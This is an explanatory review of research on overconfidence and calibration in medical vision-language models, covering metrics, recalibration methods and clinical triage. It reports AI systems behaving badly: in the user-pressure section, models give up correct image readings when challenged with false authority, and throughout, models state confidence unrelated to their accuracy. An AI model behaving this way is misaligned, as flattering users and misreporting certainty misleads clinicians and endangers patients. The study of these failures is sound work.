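People often check a chatbot by asking the same question again, and some automatic detectors work the same way. This check relies on correct answers staying the same and invented ones varying. But a model that relies on the question text can give the same invented answer each time, because the text stays the same. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports that MedGemma-27B's answers matched the ones it gave without the image 84–89% of the time, and suggests that its consistency across rewordings may partly come from language priors.

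In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, Lawal, Oli and colleagues (2026) use the term "confident confabulation" for false answers that a model repeats across samples or gives a high probability. They tested five VLMs on 4,392 questions about images from inside the digestive tract. Of all the wrong answers, 8.9% had at least 80% agreement between samples. For Lingshu-32B, the figure was 20.4%.

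In the paper's main example, Lingshu-32B was given an image of the caecum and answered "Colon" in eight of ten samples. A consistency check gave the answer a suspicion score of 0.105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it passed as reliable. The example is weaker than it looks because the caecum is the pouch at the start of the large intestine, which makes "colon" more imprecise than false.

The researchers compared nine detectors using AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some detectors used only repeated answers, while others also used the model's token probabilities. One, ReXTrust, used the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model computes its next token.

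| Model | Best score from repeated answers | Best score using token probabilities | Score using hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Lingshu-32B | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Lawal and colleagues argue that consistency checks and token probabilities are equally bad at detecting confident confabulation, but their results only partly support this. On Lingshu-32B, the model with the most repeated errors, consistency checks did slightly worse than chance, while token probabilities reached 0.75. Repeated errors made up less than a tenth of all wrong answers, too few to explain why consistency checks failed on most of the models. The models' correct answers probably varied a good deal too.

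The hidden-state scores suggest that a model's hidden states contain information about its errors that never reaches the reader. However, ReXTrust was the only detector trained on labelled examples, up to 2,400 per model, from the same dataset as the test. It could have learned which of the twelve questions asked about each image are usually answered wrongly. The labels came from GREEN, a grading model built for radiology reports, so ReXTrust may also have learned GREEN's biases.

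*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes false content that a model also produced with a blank image from false content that depended on the real one. Detectors using internal signals had their advantage on the first kind, but not necessarily on the second. They may therefore be good at detecting reliance on language but poor at detecting a misread scan.

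Confident confabulation explains the missing doubt only in a limited sense. If eight samples out of ten agree, a model whose stated confidence matched that rate of agreement would still sound fairly sure. The agreement does not explain why the answer was wrong. Lawal and colleagues attribute the error to the model's weak knowledge of this anatomy.

### Stated confidence that does not follow accuracy

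The confidence number a model gives may have little to do with the information it has about its own accuracy. Miao and Ungar (2026) studied this in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three text-only families, in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. At each layer, a model represents text as a list of several thousand numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. Researchers can look for a direction in that space along which some property changes, such as the chance that the model will answer correctly.

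They measured each model's accuracy by having it answer the same question 50 times. They fitted one direction to predict that accuracy and another to predict the confidence the model stated. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy direction explained up to 55% of the variation on new questions, and the confidence direction up to 85%. The cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.04 at every layer, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles, and −1 means opposite. Stated confidence could therefore rise while the internal accuracy signal stayed the same.

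Miao and Ungar also showed that the confidence direction affects what the model writes. They moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on mathematics questions from 18% to 86% by pushing the model's internal numbers along that direction.

How a researcher asks for confidence also seems to matter. With a different method of finding the directions, the cosine reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 when it answered and rated itself in the same reply. The mammography prompt asked for an answer and a confidence rating in one reply, so it may have produced especially poor confidence figures if the effect carries over to images.

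The near-zero cosine is weaker evidence than it appears. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, and a fitting method can produce different directions for signals that overlap. The +0.26 result suggests some overlap. The accuracy direction might also reflect how hard a question is rather than the model's chance of answering it correctly. The steering experiment is stronger evidence, but it shows only that steering can change the stated number, not that the model contains reliable information about its errors.

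In a second text-only experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models a multiple-choice question with a proposed answer. They placed the same answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, and asked how likely it was to be right. On average, stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn. The gap ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

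The models did not choose these answers. The researchers supplied each of the four options in turn, so the effect comes from where an answer appears, not from the reasoning behind it. Confidence was closer to accuracy when the answer came from the user. Models may treat text in their own turn as settled, or they may treat a user's answer as a request for correction, and the comparison does not separate these explanations.

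The same experiments suggest that training matters more than the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that training a text-prediction model further to follow instructions raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points. Using the chat format widened the gap by another 2.7 points. Tests that reward guessing over "I don't know" may contribute to the wider gap after training.

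The two text-only findings explain why a model doesn't express doubt, but not why its answer is wrong. They are consistent with the brain MRI audit, where confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers. But a VLM could also be overconfident because its internal signal of how likely it is to be right about an image is poor, and in that case matching its wording more closely to that signal would help little.

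### Pressure from the user

A model can also start with the right reading and drop it when the user objects. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user regardless of the evidence. Aranya and Desai (2026), in *To Agree or To Be Right?*, tested six VLMs with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,151 medical image questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they challenged it in three separate conversations, each time supporting the same false answer. One challenge cited a senior radiologist, one a panel of five radiologists, and one the latest professional guidelines.

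They compared the results with a hallucination score, for which lower is better. Their sycophancy score counts each time a model gave in to a challenge, weighted by its confidence beforehand. These are the results on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions.

| Model | Hallucination score | Challenges withstood | Confidence before challenge | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.309 | 0.0% | 0.914 | 0.915 |
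| MedGemma | 0.492 | 2.7% | 0.943 | 0.918 |
| LLaVA-Med | 0.626 | 13.9% | 0.786 | 0.675 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.663 | 5.0% | 0.602 | 0.575 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | 0.711 | 30.3% | 0.833 | 0.554 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.944 | 0.6% | 0.755 | 0.751 |

Qwen3-VL had the best hallucination score but gave in to pressure every time, while IDEFICS2 resisted most often but had a much worse hallucination score. Aranya and Desai conclude that grounding (reliance on the image) trades off against resistance to pressure. The rank correlation between the two scores was −0.53 over all 18 combinations of model and dataset. When they averaged each model's scores across datasets, the correlation for the six models was −0.49 and no longer statistically significant. LLaVA-1.5 does not fit the pattern, since it had the worst hallucination score and still gave in almost every time.

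The way the scores work may create part of the trade-off. The hallucination score measures how uncertain the model's word choices are when it is given blurred versions of the image, not whether its answers are correct, so a model that is always confident scores well even if it is wrong. The sycophancy score also rises with confidence. For a model that nearly always gives in to challenges, it nearly equals the model's confidence before the challenge, as the table shows for Qwen3-VL, MedGemma and LLaVA-1.5. On VQA-RAD, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.60. Replacing the sycophancy score with the plain share of challenges withstood gives a link in the same direction but with a strength of only 0.37, which means very little with six models.

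The evidence that these models give in easily is much stronger than the evidence for the trade-off. Four of the six models withstood at most 5% of challenges on VQA-RAD. Aranya and Desai suggest that training models to follow users' instructions makes them both more accurate and more obedient, but they did not compare versions of the same model with and without that training.

Sycophancy explains some of the wrong answers, because every answer that users challenged had been right. We don't know whether it also made models express less doubt, since the researchers measured confidence only before the challenge. A model that switched its answer by saying "You may be right, but the image is unclear" would have been wrong but would still have expressed doubt. Pressure from users also can't explain the errors in the brain MRI audit, where no user disagreed with the model.

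## Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

In the brain MRI audit by Sabbaghziarani and colleagues, the models' stated confidence was far above their accuracy and nearly the same for right and wrong answers. Researchers can largely correct the overconfidence with simple arithmetic and some labelled answers. The similarity between right and wrong answers is much harder to fix, because the confidence score contains little information about which answers are wrong.

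### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers put answers with similar confidence into groups, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*₉ / *N*) × |accuracy₉ − confidence₉|

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n*₉ is the number in one group, and the sum runs over all groups. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so an underconfident model can score as badly as an overconfident one. Yuetian Du and colleagues (2025), in a study of calibration in medical VQA, point out that overconfidence in a wrong answer can lead to misdiagnosis, while underconfidence may lead doctors to overlook correct advice.

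The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no groups:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*c* − *y*)²

For each answer, *c* is the confidence as a fraction, and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. A lower score is better.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

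Suppose a model answers ten questions about X-rays as follows.

| Confidence | 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% | 95% | 89% | 88% | 87% | 86% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The five answers above 90% have an average confidence of 97%, and 80% of them are right, a gap of 0.17. The other five have an average confidence of 87% and are all wrong, a gap of 0.87. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.52. The Brier score is 0.47. These confidence figures are far too high to use as probabilities. But the right answer has the higher confidence in 23 of the 24 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.96. Anyone who knew this could trust the answers above 90% much more than the rest.

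Suppose a second model gives the same ten answers and states 40% confidence every time. Four of the ten are right, so its ECE is 0, and its Brier score improves to 0.24. But its AUROC is 0.5, because its confidence is the same for every answer. A low ECE is therefore no evidence that a reader can use a model's confidence to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

### Eight overconfident models

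Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight open models from three families on 2,012 questions from the public datasets VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med. A third of the questions were yes/no and the rest were open-ended. They asked each question 20 times and measured the model's confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer. A language model judged whether the answers were correct.

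| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 30 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 30 |
| InternVL3-2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 22 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 19 |
| InternVL3-38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 22 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 21 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 28 |

Every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Larger models were not reliably better calibrated. Byun and colleagues compared smaller and larger members of each family on different types of question, and calibration improved with size in 8 of the 15 comparisons and worsened in 7. The largest model had only 38 billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about the leading commercial models.

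The gap between confidence and accuracy was wider on open-ended questions than on yes/no questions. Byun and colleagues suggest that a fixed set of answers restrains the model. Guessing may also explain part of the difference, since a model that guesses still gets about half of a balanced set of yes/no questions right.

They also tried different ways of asking the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models to state their confidence. They asked for step-by-step reasoning, warned the models that confident wrong answers would be penalised, asked for the confidence in a separate message, and let the models use phrases such as "very likely" instead of numbers. None of these improved calibration consistently, and several made it worse. Asking for three candidate answers with a probability for each did help, but on open-ended questions it only reduced the average ECE from 0.419 to 0.356. The warning about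 penalties was only a sentence in a prompt, and training a model with a real penalty for confident errors might have a different effect.

### Correcting the number afterwards

If a model is overconfident in a regular way, researchers can leave the model alone and correct its number. Platt scaling is a common method. Researchers first collect answers that they have already marked right or wrong, along with the model's confidence *c* in each. They then fit an S-shaped curve that converts confidence into the probability of being right:

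corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(*ac* + *d*))

The fitting procedure finds the values of *a* and *d* that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely. Software then applies the same curve to the confidence of each new answer.

For the ten X-ray answers above, the best-fitting curve turns 99% confidence into about 97%, 95% into about 52%, and 89% or lower into less than 1%. Ten answers are far too few for a trustworthy curve, but they show how the method spreads out scores crowded near the top.

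Byun and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, so they tested each curve only on questions they had not used to fit it. Across the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, Platt scaling reduced the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on yes/no questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended ones, far more than any change of prompt did.

The remaining error may be larger than these figures. When a model gives nearly all its answers a similar confidence, most fall into one or two ECE groups, and errors within a group can cancel out. Byun and colleagues therefore prefer a variant, adaptive calibration error, which puts the same number of answers in each group. This error was still about 0.10 after Platt scaling for both types of question. Some of it is probably due to chance, because each test fold had only about 134 yes/no questions, which were then divided into groups.

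Platt scaling can't improve the ranking of answers by confidence. As long as *a* is positive, the curve always rises, so an answer that started with higher confidence than another still has higher confidence after the correction. In the example, the wrong answer drops from 96% to about 71%, while the right answer drops from 95% to about 52%. The AUROC stays at 0.96.

When a model's confidence scores rank its answers poorly, correcting the scores improves their calibration but leaves them nearly useless. On yes/no questions, the stated confidence of InternVL3-8B had an AUROC of 0.522, barely above chance. Platt scaling cut its adaptive calibration error from 0.176 to 0.094 but left the AUROC unchanged. The corrected scores are close to those of the model that always states 40%, so a reader could learn from them how often the model is right overall, but almost nothing about whether to check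 a particular answer.

### Adding a signal from the image

To change the ranking, the correction needs information that the confidence score lacks. Byun and colleagues took theirs from the image, using a method they call hallucination-aware calibration. The model answers each question ten times with the original image and ten times with a slightly altered version that still shows the same medical content. An existing method, VASE, compares the two sets of answers and produces a hallucination score *h*, which is higher when the answers seem less grounded in the image. The researchers then add this score to the Platt formula:

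corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(*ac* + *bh* + *d*))

The fitted value of *b* was zero or negative every time, so a higher hallucination score (*h*) never raised the corrected confidence. Two answers with the same stated confidence can receive different corrected confidence, and an answer with a high *h* can drop below one with lower stated confidence.

The method raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points across all eight models. The gain was 7.3 points on open-ended questions, and 10.1 points on those questions when the method started from the model's stated confidence. For InternVL3-8B, correcting the stated confidence on open-ended questions raised AUROC from 0.614 to 0.742. The corrected score would still rank the wrong answer above the right one in about a quarter of pairs of right and wrong answers.

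Results on yes/no questions were inconsistent, and the AUROC of LLaVA-NeXT-7B's stated confidence fell slightly. The hallucination score was only weakly related to correctness on these questions. For two models, the researchers got better results by replacing that score with the difference between the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no".

The method needs few labelled examples. Most of the benefit appeared with 10 to 25, and the results levelled off after 100 to 200. However, it needs 20 extra answers for every question, which can be generated in parallel. The first examples also have to be marked, which a language model did in this study. All eight models were general-purpose, and the LLaVA-NeXT models date from early 2024, so it is unclear whether medical models or the newest commercial ones would show the same gains.

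### Least reliable where accuracy is lowest

Fazla and colleagues compared eight ways of estimating uncertainty in their twelve VLMs. The methods used token probabilities, disagreement between repeated answers, and the spread of those answers after another model had turned them into numbers. They did not test stated confidence. They took 210 questions for each of eight image types from GMAI-MMBench, a large medical benchmark.

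The simplest method, using the probability of the chosen letter, was the best or among the best at separating right answers from wrong ones for 11 of the 12 models. Even so, its highest AUROC was 0.72, for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and for Molmo-7B it was slightly below chance. The method was also among the worst calibrated for several models, including both versions of MedGemma. A hospital might therefore choose one score for deciding which answers to check and a different one for showing doctors a percentage.

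For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate model, the reliability of confidence depended more on image type than on method. Confidence was most reliable on MRI scans, where accuracy was 69%, and least reliable on endoscopy images and tissue slides, where accuracy was 34% and 32%. On those last two types, ECE was around 0.40 and nearly every method had an AUROC below 0.6.

Fazla and colleagues conclude that uncertainty estimates fail where readers need them most. Part of this pattern is unavoidable. If a model is equally confident about every type of image, its ECE must rise as its accuracy falls. Poor discrimination is also expected when accuracy is close to chance (about 25% on this benchmark), because many of the right answers are then lucky guesses, and no score could separate those from unlucky ones. But the models could have reported low confidence for all of these guesses, and they did not.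 A model that guesses on tissue slides could still be well calibrated if its confidence there were about 30%.

The pattern was common but not universal, with accuracy and AUROC having a correlation of at least 0.5 across image types in 74 of the 96 combinations of model and method. Each correlation rests on only eight points, and one of Molmo-7B's was strongly negative. Unlike AUROC, the ECE figures also depend on how Fazla and colleagues converted each method's scores to a scale from 0 to 1, because several of the methods don't produce probabilities. The models are also dated. Several came out in 2024, and the only commercial one was GPT-4.1-Mini, a small model from 2025.

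The scores did not reflect some of the plainest expressions of doubt. Fazla and colleagues recorded a failed extraction when a response did not map to an option. These responses included nonsense, but also explicit refusals and statements that the model needed more context. In some of those cases, the question didn't match the image, or the image quality was too poor to answer from.

### When none of the options is right

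Unlike a patient's question, a multiple-choice question normally comes with a list of options that includes the correct answer. Fazla and colleagues therefore changed their questions in two ways. One version kept the right answer and added the option "None of the options is correct". The other replaced the right answer with that option. If the right answer was "pneumothorax", for example, "None of the options is correct" took its place and became the right choice.

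Adding a "none" option lowered accuracy only slightly, by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Replacing the right answer with "none" lowered it by 12.3 to 32.7 points. Molmo-7B fell from 34% to under 2%, so it almost never chose "none" when that was the correct answer.

A useful uncertainty score should rise sharply in the second version, but the scores mostly stayed about the same, and for some models they fell. Expected calibration error (ECE) therefore rose by more than 10 percentage points for most combinations of model and method. The clearest exception was Qwen2.5-VL-72B when Fazla and colleagues measured how much its answers varied across repeated runs. Its accuracy fell by 16 points and its uncertainty rose by 11, so its ECE rose by only 2.5 points. Larger models may be better at noticing that something is missing, but this one result isn't enough to show that.

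The test is artificial, and it doesn't separate two possible causes of a wrong answer. A model might fail to see that the image shows none of the listed findings. It might also avoid "none" because it has learned from exam questions that one of the specific options is nearly always right. In both cases, the model answers wrongly and expresses no more doubt than before.

The uncertainty on the original question was more informative. Fazla and colleagues took the questions that each model first answered correctly and checked whether the original uncertainty predicted which answers would become wrong after they changed the options. When they only added "none" as an option, the best AUROC was 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-Mini, but when they replaced the right answer, it fell to 0.65 and 0.63. They describe this as evidence of a signal that is too weak to predict whether an individual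 answer will change.

These results are consistent with each other if the uncertainty score mainly reflects how strongly a model favours one option over the others. Such a score can identify a right answer that the model only narrowly favoured, but it can stay low when every option is wrong and the model strongly favours one of them.

### How much work a model could do alone

Recalibration adjusts the confidence score after the model has answered, but does not change the answer's wording. It therefore helps the reader only if the software displays the score, or if a hospital uses the score to decide which answers a doctor must check.

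In *Calibrated Triage, Not Autonomy*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) asked how much imaging work a model could safely handle alone, based on a confidence score. In the revised version, *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested nine confidence scores on five open models with three sets of medical image questions. They set a tolerated error rate, such as 20%, and looked for a confidence cut-off above which a hospital could accept answers without review.

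The researchers tested 100 confidence cut-offs on questions with known answers. For each cut-off, they calculated an upper limit on the error rate among the accepted answers, allowing for chance. They kept the lowest cut-off whose limit was within the tolerated rate. If no cut-off qualified, the model was not allowed to answer any questions alone. The method guarantees, with 95% probability, that the error rate among accepted answers will stay within the tolerated rate on future questions of the same kind.

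The table gives the share of answers that could go without review at a 20% error rate. Some of the scores came from probes, small models trained to predict errors from the VLM's internal numbers. The researchers first trained the probes on everyday photographs, then retrained two of them on medical questions. They used half of the labelled medical questions for training and the other half to set the cut-off.

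| Questions | Five models together, no medical training of the score | Five models together, retrained score | Best single model, any score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE (X-ray, CT and MRI) | 11.5% | 37.6% | 70.0% |
| GMAI-MMBench (many image types) | 7.1% | 9.3% | 26.0% |
| PATH-VQA (pathology) | 0% | 11.4% | 30.7% |

The combined figures for the five models are low partly because they use one cut-off for models with accuracies from 31% to 72%. A hospital would normally use one model, so the last column is closer to its situation, although it shows the best case. Two of the five models could handle little or nothing alone on any of the three sets.

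An error rate of 20% is also very high for medicine, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose it only as an illustration. At 10%, no cut-off worked for the five models together in the main experiments, and the best single model could handle 27% of SLAKE answers. At 5%, no cut-off worked for any model or score. In the brain MRI follow-up, too, no confidence cut-off brought any model's error rate down to 5%.

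Accepting every answer above 80% confidence, which would spare hospitals the labelling, was unreliable. In 12 of the 28 cases where this rule accepted any answers, more than 20% of the accepted answers were wrong. Choosing the cut-off that had looked good enough on the labelled questions, without allowing for chance, was also unreliable. Across all the sample sizes tested, its error rate on new questions exceeded 20% more than half the time.

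Neither ECE nor AUROC predicted how much work a confidence score would save. On SLAKE, the score with the lowest ECE (0.031) let the models handle 7.6% of answers, while a simple score based on token probabilities let them handle 11.5%. On GMAI-MMBench, two scores had almost the same AUROC (0.627 and 0.625), but one let the models handle 2.1% of answers and the other 7.1%. AUROC covers the whole range of confidence, whereas a hospital that accepts only the most confident answers needs to know how many of those answers are wrong.

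A score can also predict errors without using the image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a classifier on the questions' wording and category labels, without any images or answers. On SLAKE, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than the best score without medical training, with an AUROC of 0.786 against 0.695. It had learned which kinds of question the models usually get right. Such a classifier can help sort work, but it can't warn a doctor that the model has misread an unusual scan on an easy question.

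Another test replaced medical images with unrelated photographs and identified the answers that never changed. These answers had been slightly less accurate than the others, so a calibrated confidence score should have been about 1.7 points lower for them. None of the trained probes gave them significantly lower confidence, before or after retraining, and some gave them higher confidence. The only score that was significantly lower for these answers came from asking the model whether its own answer was correct. The expected difference was small, so this failure would matter little on these questions, but it suggests that a high score does not show that the model used the image.

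A language model marked the answers in this study, and no doctor checked its marks. The test questions also used images that appeared in the labelled questions. When the researchers adjusted for this overlap, the SLAKE figures for scores without medical training fell to zero, while the figure for the best retrained score was 30.6%.

### Whether a correction carries over

The guarantee applies only to questions like the ones a hospital has labelled. If the hospital's scanners or patients change, the model's confidence scores may no longer match its accuracy. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) tested such changes in more than 1,638 experiments on retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays.

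Sharifdeen and colleagues tested CLIP and similar medical models, which are older and simpler than chatbots. Such a model compares an image with a short description of each possible diagnosis and picks the closest match. It doesn't write an answer, so it cannot hedge, and Sharifdeen and colleagues do not claim that their results extend to medical VQA. Some of the models were underconfident on retinal photographs, unlike the eight VLMs that Byun and colleagues tested.

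One CLIP model had an ECE of 4.4% and an accuracy of 69% on retinal photographs from the datasets it was tuned on. On photographs from other datasets, its ECE rose to 33.7% and its accuracy fell to 33%. Training on medical images usually improved calibration but did not guarantee it. The medical model MedCLIP had an ECE of 24% on chest X-rays even without a change of dataset.

Sharifdeen and colleagues also ranked seven calibration approaches on one dataset and checked whether the ranking held on another. Across 30 comparisons, the rank correlation averaged −0.06 and was never significantly positive. The approach that worked best on familiar images was therefore no more likely than the others to work best on new ones. Their own method had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in 10 of 12 settings on familiar datasets, but in only 4 of 12 on new ones.

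Byun and colleagues got more encouraging results when they fitted hallucination-aware calibration on one of their three datasets and tested it on the others. The choice of dataset made relatively little difference. Their formula has only three fitted numbers, so it is less likely to fit the quirks of one dataset. But their datasets were all public collections with similar questions, and moving between hospitals could be a bigger change. A hospital that replaces its scanners would need to mark a new sample of answers before relying on the old correction.

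## Expressing calibrated doubt in clinical answers

Correcting a confidence score does not change the wording of an answer, so the model has to express doubt in the answer itself, about the specific claim that may be wrong, and more strongly when an error is more likely. Training can partly teach models to do this. Most of the evidence on whether models detect missing information comes from text-only questions, so it may not apply to images.

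### Five levels of expressed doubt

Jiang and colleagues published their rubric in September 2026 and revised it in October. Its five-point scale for expressed uncertainty is easy to apply to images, although they wrote it for text records.

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a hazy patch at the base of the right lung. Pneumonia is the best explanation, but the patch may instead be atelectasis, the collapse of part of the lung. The patient also took a shallow breath, which makes the base of the lung hard to read.

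| Score | What the answer does | The same sentence at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expresses false certainty | "The patient has pneumonia at the base of the right lung." |
| 2 | Adds only a generic caution | "The patient has pneumonia at the base of the right lung, but please consult a doctor." |
| 3 | Names the source of the doubt | "This looks like pneumonia at the base of the right lung, but with such a shallow breath atelectasis cannot be excluded." |
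| 4 | Matches its confidence to the evidence and separates what is established from what is uncertain | "There is a hazy patch at the base of the right lung, which is probably pneumonia but could be atelectasis, as the patient took only a shallow breath." |
| 5 | Also grades its conclusions and suggests a proportionate next step | "There is a hazy patch at the base of the right lung, probably pneumonia and possibly atelectasis, and a second X-ray after a deep breath would help to tell them apart." |

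A grader can't apply this scale from the wording alone. The lowest score requires genuine ambiguity, so "There is no fracture" is not false certainty if the X-ray is clear. A score of 4 requires confidence that fits the evidence, so "probably pneumonia" qualifies only if pneumonia is the likelier explanation for the image. If the patch looked much more like a collapse, the same sentence would be misleading despite the hedge. Jiang and colleagues add that a high score on one case does not show calibration, which requires comparing confidence with outcomes over many cases.

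Other parts of the rubric discourage needless doubt. An answer that doesn't request an essential piece of information can score at most 2 for seeking information, however many other questions it includes, and the top score requires it to avoid unnecessary questions. In an emergency, the top score for urging care requires a clear recommendation without hedging that could affect the patient's outcome. An answer can therefore express doubt about whether an X-ray shows air trapped around the lung and still state plainly that the patient needs emergency care.

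### Why a hedge has to vary

A developer could avoid confident errors by making the model hedge every answer. This seems safe, since no false claim would ever appear without a warning. But a hedge tells the reader something only if the model uses it more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds of an error after a hedge = odds of an error before × (share of wrong answers hedged / share of right answers hedged)

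Suppose 30 of a model's 100 answers are wrong. If the model hedges all 100, the fraction in brackets is 1, and a hedged answer is wrong 30% of the time, which is what the reader would have assumed without the hedge. Now suppose it hedges 24 of the 30 wrong answers and 14 of the 70 right ones. The fraction becomes 0.8/0.2, or 4. About 63% of the hedged answers are now wrong, compared with about 10% of the others, so the reader knows which ones to check.

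Hedging every answer is unsafe because doctors act on hedges. If a model always wrote "possible", doctors would order scans for some healthy people and delay treatment for some who were plainly ill.

If a model is often wrong, hedging every answer is still more honest than always sounding certain. But the developer could give readers the same information by publishing the model's error rate once, without weakening every sentence.

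### Missing information and missing answers

A model that expressed doubt well would become less confident when a question lacked something needed to answer it. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested this in August with five language models and 500 text-only questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions. Each model chose an option and stated its confidence.

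In one experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues added a warning to each question. The mildest said that some clinical details might be incomplete, and the strongest said that the information might be insufficient for a definitive diagnosis. The models' confidence hardly changed. Even with the strongest warning, GPT-4o's average confidence fell only from 91% to 90%, and the largest drop was from 90% to 86%, for GPT-4o-mini. They conclude that the models fail to take in signals of uncertainty.

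That conclusion is too strong, because the researchers withheld no information. The questions, options and correct answers stayed the same, and the models' accuracy changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. A model may therefore be right to keep its confidence when only the warning changes. The warnings also had some effect on the errors that matter most. GPT-4o's rate of wrong answers with high confidence fell from 18% to 13%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 25% to 16%.

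The other experiment replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". A wrong answer counted as a confident error if its stated confidence was above 80%.

| Model | Mean confidence, original questions | Mean confidence, right option removed | Chose "insufficient information" | Confident errors, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% | 69% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
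| GPT-4o | 91% | 86% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 87% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 91% | 97% | 15.6% | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 100% | 23.8% | 76.0% |

No model abstained in more than 38% of cases. LLaMA and Mistral became more confident after the correct answer was removed, although the instructions also differed slightly between the experiments.

Abstention is an incomplete measure of doubt. GPT-5 abstained about half as often as GPT-4o, but its confidence fell much further. Only 23% of its wrong answers were confident errors, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. Ranking the models by abstention would put GPT-5 near the bottom, even though its answers gave the clearest warning that something was wrong.

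The replacement option is also odd, because a question with no correct option listed does not necessarily lack clinical information, and a doctor who knew the answer would want to choose "none of these". Failing to choose "insufficient information" is therefore a weak sign of poor judgement, unlike choosing a wrong diagnosis with 97% confidence, which is a strong one. Neither experiment removed a symptom, a test result or an image, so the study does not show how models respond when clinical information is actually missing.

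In 2025, Griot and colleagues built a broader test, MetaMedQA, which includes medical questions whose correct option is missing and others that nobody could answer. They argued that language models lack metacognition, or awareness of the limits of their knowledge, which reliable medical reasoning requires. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) applied the benchmark's 1,373 items to two OpenAI models, asking each for an answer, a confidence figure and a judgement on whether it needed more information.

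| Measure | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Mean confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Recognised that the right option was missing | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Recognised that the question was unanswerable | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5 did far better than GPT-4.1-nano on every measure, so the claim that language models simply lack this ability no longer holds. It still failed to recognise 44% of the unanswerable questions, and its wrong answers had high average confidence. A model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions may therefore still fail to notice an unanswerable one. The comparison does not show what caused the improvement, because GPT-4.1-nano is both older and much smaller.

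These were all text questions. When Fazla and colleagues removed the correct answer option from questions about medical images, the uncertainty scores of the twelve vision-language models they tested mostly stayed about the same, but those models were older than GPT-5.5.

### How well radiologists' words match the facts

Human experts are an imperfect standard for models to copy. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) checked whether the phrases radiologists use to express certainty match how often a condition is present. They collected 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, dated January to September 2023. They treated the X-ray report as a prediction and the CT report as the truth, because a CT scan shows much more detail.

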